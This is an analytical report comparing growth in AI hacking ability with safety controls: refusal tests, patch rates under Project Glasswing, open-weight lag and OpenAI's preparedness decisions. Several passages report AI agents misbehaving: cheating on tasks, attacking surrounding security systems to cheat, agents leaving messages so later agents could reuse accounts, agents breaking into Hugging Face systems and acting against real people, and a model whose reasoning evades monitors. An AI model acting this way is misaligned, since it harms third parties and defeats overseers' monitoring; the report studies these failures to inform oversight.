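OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion from its alignment evaluations, in which Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The choice of situations probably explains much of the disagreement. OpenAI's conclusion covers a range of evaluations, while AISI chose a setting in which real models had already misbehaved, and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one dangerous kind of situation.

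Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a third kind of situation, and its results also favour OpenAI's models. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. But AISI's simulations used an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and these results don't show how that model would have done.

A low rate is weak evidence about untested situations. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It said readers should also consider evidence that the model can recognise tests.

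The July incident also shows why evaluators can't always treat runs as independent. Misconduct occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Because agents influenced one another, the nine runs are much weaker evidence of a 21% misconduct rate than nine independent runs would be.

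Developers also use monitors to catch misconduct as it happens. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### How fast people repair the software

Another way to limit harm is to repair the software that a model could attack. Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this purpose when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that companies and open-source groups get access to the model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain it.

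Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded Anthropic's public count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

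In those 164 days, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. At three a day, clearing the November list would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

That is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, and some of them may be false alarms. Maintainers will also decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. Many of the reports were probably recent, because Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in November.

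A fairer measure of speed would be the share of flaws reported in a given month that had a patch within 90 days. Comparing this share across months would show whether repair was getting faster. The totals can't show this, because the overall share patched rises when old reports have had longer to be fixed and falls when a large batch of new ones arrives.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker picture. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 202 fixes by 8 September and only 217 by 2 November, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings between those dates.

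Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes covers only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's count of 629 covers every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Anthropic's count is the better measure of repair, although it may include a few patches that maintainers would have made anyway, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines it as any patch that arrived after the report. Without a September value for Anthropic's count, these figures can't show whether repair slowed as much as VulnCheck's comparison suggests.

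Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears about a flaw. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%. The firms confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and many confirmed flaws are waiting because neither it nor the firms have the capacity to report them. A model that finds flaws faster would mainly add to this backlog.

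In October, Anthropic began offering unreviewed findings to open-source projects that opt in. This shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos, only one of which was a flaw, with low severity. According to VulnCheck, the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

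That is a much poorer record than the 94.2% of reviewed findings that the security firms confirmed. But curl is one project, and the firms also count a flaw as real if the maintainers already knew about it or don't plan to fix it. Cornelißen's much smaller search produced 120 reports to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of those flaws. He attributes the difference to checking every finding before reporting it, which takes time and limits how many he can report.

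Counting patches also gives every flaw equal weight. Repairing ten minor flaws may do less good than repairing one that lets an attacker take over a server. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that most of the flaws weren't useful to attackers, or that maintainers repaired them in time.

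The public counts may understate the benefits of Glasswing because they leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. They also cover only flaws found by Claude models, so they don't include a repair rate for those that GPT-6 Astra discovered. A released patch protects only the computers whose owners install it, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure how many owners do.

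## Comparing the two rates and deciding on release

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests went through 2.3 halvings, while the time horizon implied by Epoch AI's general index less than doubled. If a halving of failures counts as much as a doubling of task length, OpenAI's safeguards improved more than twice as fast as its models. But Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, and Sol never did. Measured as a ratio, that rise from zero is larger than any possible improvement in refusals.

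Neither comparison is meaningful, because there is no basis for treating one halving of failures as equivalent to one doubling of task length. Anyone who claims that capabilities are growing faster than control therefore has to explain how they compared the two rates.

Evaluators can compare how long a protection takes to prepare with how soon people will need it. They can also check whether the measures a safety framework requires were ready when a model crossed the threshold. A third method is to follow a single risk, such as a criminal using a public model to break into a company, and estimate whether it has grown or shrunk once the safeguards are applied. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

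### Comparing lead times

Lead times are all in months, so they're easy to compare. If the time horizon doubles every T months, then over L months the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Task length grows about 2.1 times in that period at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, and about 1.5 times at its older estimate of 8 months. A test that was just hard enough when work began would therefore be too easy by the time it was ready.

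Test designers can allow for this by planning for future models. If a test takes five months to build and should stay hard for another six, its tasks need to be about 5 times as long as those that challenge today's best models at the faster rate, or 2.6 times at the slower rate. Even that may not be enough, because the calculation assumes steady growth and a generational jump can use up that margin at once. AISI also estimates its doubling times from short exercises, so they're only a rough guide to cyber ranges.

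A doubling of task length doesn't mean a doubling of danger. Suppose that breaking into a certain company would take a human expert 20 hours, and that a model's chance of success follows METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. These are the effects of three doublings of the 50% time horizon:

| Time horizon | Chance of breaking in |
|---|---|
| From 2 to 4 hours | From 12% to 20% |
| From 16 to 32 hours | From 45% to 60% |
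| From 128 to 256 hours | From 83% to 90% |

None of the three doubles the chance of success, and the last hardly matters to this company. The danger also depends on who can use the model, whether anyone is watching the network, and what there is to steal. The danger could more than double if the longer tasks include attacks on much more valuable targets.

### How long defenders have

The lead time that matters most to defenders is the lag between the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and the best open-weight models. Once people can download a model, its developer can't withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place. The lag is therefore roughly the time between a new hacking ability appearing behind safeguards and becoming available without them.

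AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

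DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short exercises. On the range The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag there was more than seven months. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

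The midpoint of the estimated lag fell from 8 months to 5.5, which would give defenders nearly a third less time. But the two estimates overlap, and the newer one is based on two models. The true lag may also be slightly shorter, because AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of the open-weight models. AISI warned that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

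The lag is closer to an upper limit on preparation time than an estimate of it, because attackers can jailbreak or steal a closed model before an open one catches up. Defenders may also get access late, and after they find a flaw, someone has to write a patch and every affected organisation has to install it. A company that gets access a month after release and takes three months to find and repair its worst flaws finishes just in time if the lag is four months, and has three months to spare if it is seven. A developer can give defenders more time by giving them access before everyone else.

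### Were the measures ready?

Checking readiness requires only a threshold and a list of required measures, not a trend line. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires such safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

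Astra is a good test case because OpenAI published dated notices as it went along. The sequence in August and September 2026 was:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that much of this work was still paused and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold |
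| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement-learning run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was "Critical" and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

The controls on development were late. On the day of the first notice, some Astra work was running without protections that OpenAI now considered necessary, and eleven days later OpenAI still hadn't moved all of that work to secure systems. The safeguards for release were ready on time by OpenAI's own judgement, but only because it delayed the release to finish them.

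A company that follows its framework will always have its safeguards ready at release, so the length of the delay before release is more informative than whether the safeguards were ready. If each generation needed a longer delay than the last, safeguards would probably be falling behind, even though every model met the rules when it came out.

A developer can also have effective safeguards but not apply them everywhere they are needed. During a hacking test earlier in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards already in its public products would have prevented the break-in. But it acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had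 tools.

The weakness of this method is that OpenAI both writes the thresholds and decides when a model has crossed one. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI can also change the standard, as it did in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. That's an improvement, but it means that a model judged ready in 2026 has met a different standard from one judged ready in 2024.

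### Following one risk

Suppose an attacker wants a public model to carry out a hacking task. The attacker has to get past the safeguards, and the model then has to succeed. If each jailbreak attempt works with probability q, the attacker makes up to n attempts, and the unlocked model completes the task with probability s, the overall chance is

(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) × s

OpenAI's jailbreak tests give a q of 41% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. In Irregular's tests against real products, Sol solved 15% of the challenges and Astra 38%, which can stand in for s. The results are:

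| Jailbreak attempts | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 15% | 22% |

Astra is about half as dangerous as Sol when an attacker tries once, and about one and a half times as dangerous when an attacker tries ten times. Its better safeguards outweigh its better hacking only when attackers make few attempts. If OpenAI closes suspicious accounts after two or three attempts, most attackers stay in the part of the table where Astra is safer. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that works every time, q becomes 1 and the risk depends only on what the model can do.

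These figures don't estimate the risk of real attacks, because the two companies used different tasks and the formula assumes that jailbreak attempts are independent and that the hardest requests are no more likely to be refused than others. But the result for Zero Energy would hold under most changes to the assumptions. Sol never succeeded at that task, so its risk is close to zero however often its safeguards fail. Astra nearly always succeeds, so its risk is about 8.5% after a single attempt. Stronger refusals can make up for a model becoming more reliable at a task it could already do, but when a task has only just become possible, the risk rises unless the refusals are almost perfect.

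Evaluators need a separate calculation for harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour, since the same document reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol.

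A drop that large seems unlikely. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade its monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to. In a different set of tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Astra misbehaved more often than Sol in AISI's simulations. Whether Astra is more or less likely to misbehave than Sol is therefore still disputed, and weaker monitoring makes this harder to settle.

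### Has control fallen behind?

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices people use to manage risk and oversee the most capable models. AISI was especially concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes the most capable models as "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks".

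AISI's claim is the narrower of the two and holds up well. Lead times support it for testing, since models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. The readiness check supports it for development, since OpenAI had to stop work while it improved its security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI also had to pause its riskiest hacking tests, after its agents acted against real people. It restarted most testing only around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Following one risk gives no clear result, because the answer depends on how persistent the attacker is.

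The committee's claim covers far more, including the law. The gaps it lists include powers to get access to models, independent checks of companies' safety claims and a power to stop dangerous activity. Parliament rarely passes a major law within one or two doubling times, so comparing lead times supports the committee's claim here. But the claim doesn't hold for every control measure, because some have plainly improved.

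The best evidence on the other side is that safeguards against misuse have become stronger. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak one model for biological misuse as they had needed for another released six months earlier. OpenAI's refusal rates also rose a lot between Sol and Astra, and the company had these safeguards in place before release. So for closed models, the evidence on readiness and lead times is fairly encouraging, and the residual risk from attackers who don't try very hard probably fell.

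None of this helps with open-weight models, whose safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused an exercise, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. When safeguards stop almost nobody, the risk from each model rises with its capability, and the only protection left is the time before the model is released.

Optimists about that period point out that defenders can use the same models as attackers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, on using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate attacks, and automate the response. Repairing a flaw has an important advantage over having a model refuse to exploit it, because the repair protects against every model, including stolen and open-weight ones, and no prompt can undo it.

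The obstacle is how long repairs take. By 2 November, nearly seven months after Anthropic started Project Glasswing, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported to them. Seven months is the longest lag in AISI's current estimate. Even allowing for recent reports and false alarms, the 12% figure gives no reason to assume that maintainers will finish in time. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* tells organisations to get ready for many patches addressing decades of neglected problems. Attackers can also use each patch to find the flaw it fixes on computers that haven't installed it.

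Two sides with equal access may still not be evenly matched. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides can find flaws equally well, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and insiders. This seems plausible, and it would mean that a defender could keep up with AI in software but lose ground elsewhere, which measurements of patches or refusals would not detect.

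### The "cannot rule out" rule

Companies have to decide what to do with a new model long before anyone settles these questions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the notice of 7 August, describes one such decision. OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and the judgement of experts. It said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and it tightened its controls at once.

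This rule reverses the usual burden of proof. Suppose a framework required extra protection for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval extending to 55 hours. An evaluator who acts on the central estimate would leave the protections unchanged, while one who acts on what the tests can't rule out would strengthen them. The two rules differ most just after a generational jump, when the new model has reached the ceiling of the tests and the intervals are widest.

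The argument for the stricter rule is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a harm of size H, it's worth taking on average when the probability p of that harm satisfies

p > c/H

If the harm would be 20 times as large as the cost of a precaution that prevents it, a 5% chance of harm is enough to justify the precaution, and waiting for 50% would be a mistake. If the precaution would only halve the harm, the chance must be at least 10% to justify the same cost.

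OpenAI's precautions took considerable time and computing power. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The system first runs lightweight detectors on the model's internal activity at every token, then passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. This applies the same rule on a much smaller scale, because staff don't need proof of misconduct before they intervene.

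The estimate for Astra became firmer within 25 days. Experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. When the browser opened a prepared web page, Astra's attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI then rated Astra "Critical", and AISI's results in December supported the rating.

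The early warning was right this time, but one correct warning is weak evidence for the rule, because a company that warned about every model would also have been right about Astra. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know how often a company said it couldn't rule something out and later ruled it out.

### Three kinds of restriction

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April with Mythos Preview and gave access to participants in Project Glasswing but not to the public. Limiting access is attractive when the capability estimate is uncertain because it doesn't depend on the model refusing every harmful prompt. But it excludes defenders the developer didn't choose and leaves fewer outsiders able to check the developer's claims.

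Restricting release also works only while other developers are behind. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's early checkpoint on The Last Ones within weeks. The RUSI commentary argued that Mythos Preview belonged to a class of capability that would probably spread, and mentioned a specialised hacking model from OpenAI and a system for finding flaws from the Chinese security company 360. If that's right, one company's restraint can give defenders a head start but can't stop the capability from spreading.

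OpenAI released Astra more widely but restricted what most people could do with it. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the start of the release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced hacking work, and defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI gave accounts it considered risky a model that refused a broader range of requests.

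This kept most of Astra's benefits, but the decision relied much more on the safeguards than Anthropic's had. OpenAI also warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate users' ordinary work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking. At the end of the month, Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported another delay and said that GPT-6.1 would probably be late.

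The NCSC can't restrict a model, so its warning on 1 December focused on other organisations' defences. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic government standards. The NCSC also said that the Zero Energy results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

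The NCSC gave its advice without waiting for that proof. It told organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet, replace old systems they can't patch or monitor, and install patches on exposed systems within hours. It considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. This fits AISI's lag of four to seven months, which would run from Astra's September release to between January and April 2027.

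### Whether to act before the estimate is firm

The main reason to act early is that protections often take longer to prepare than the time remaining. AISI published the Zero Energy results 116 days after OpenAI's notice. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows by a factor of about 1.75 in that period. Had OpenAI waited for the outside result before securing its development work, it would have run a "Critical" model for nearly four months under controls designed for a weaker one. If models keep reaching the tests' ceilings, evaluators may not have a firm estimate before the next model arrives.

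Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little, because a company can lift an access limit in an afternoon but nobody can recall an open-weight model. In an open letter, the UK government similarly advised businesses to plan for rapid growth in the best models' capabilities over the next year. Most of the NCSC's recommendations would be worth following even if that growth slowed, because ordinary criminals also exploit unpatched systems.

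There are serious arguments against acting early. Weak tests can't rule out much, so the rule can penalize a developer for uncertainty that comes from poor testing rather than from the model. This is partly useful because it gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, but a developer could also avoid the problem by not looking very hard for dangerous capabilities. Announcing that a model may be dangerously capable is also good advertising, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a warning is sincere. Repeated false alarms would make people less likely to respond to a real one.

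Precautions can also slow the work that would make them unnecessary. Restricting help with hacking keeps some defenders from finding flaws, and security pauses can delay safety research, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new systems first. AISI had suspended its riskiest hacking tests when Astra came out, so it had fewer ways to find out what the model could do, although it ran simulated tests before the release.

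These objections apply much more to some precautions than to others. Closer monitoring, better isolation and a few weeks of restricted access cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, so a modest probability of "Critical" ability is enough to justify them. Banning a model for a year would require much stronger evidence, because it would also deprive defenders of the model while other developers caught up. A developer that wants to release the weights of a model near the threshold should have to show that release is safe, because it can't take the weights back if it turns out to be wrong.
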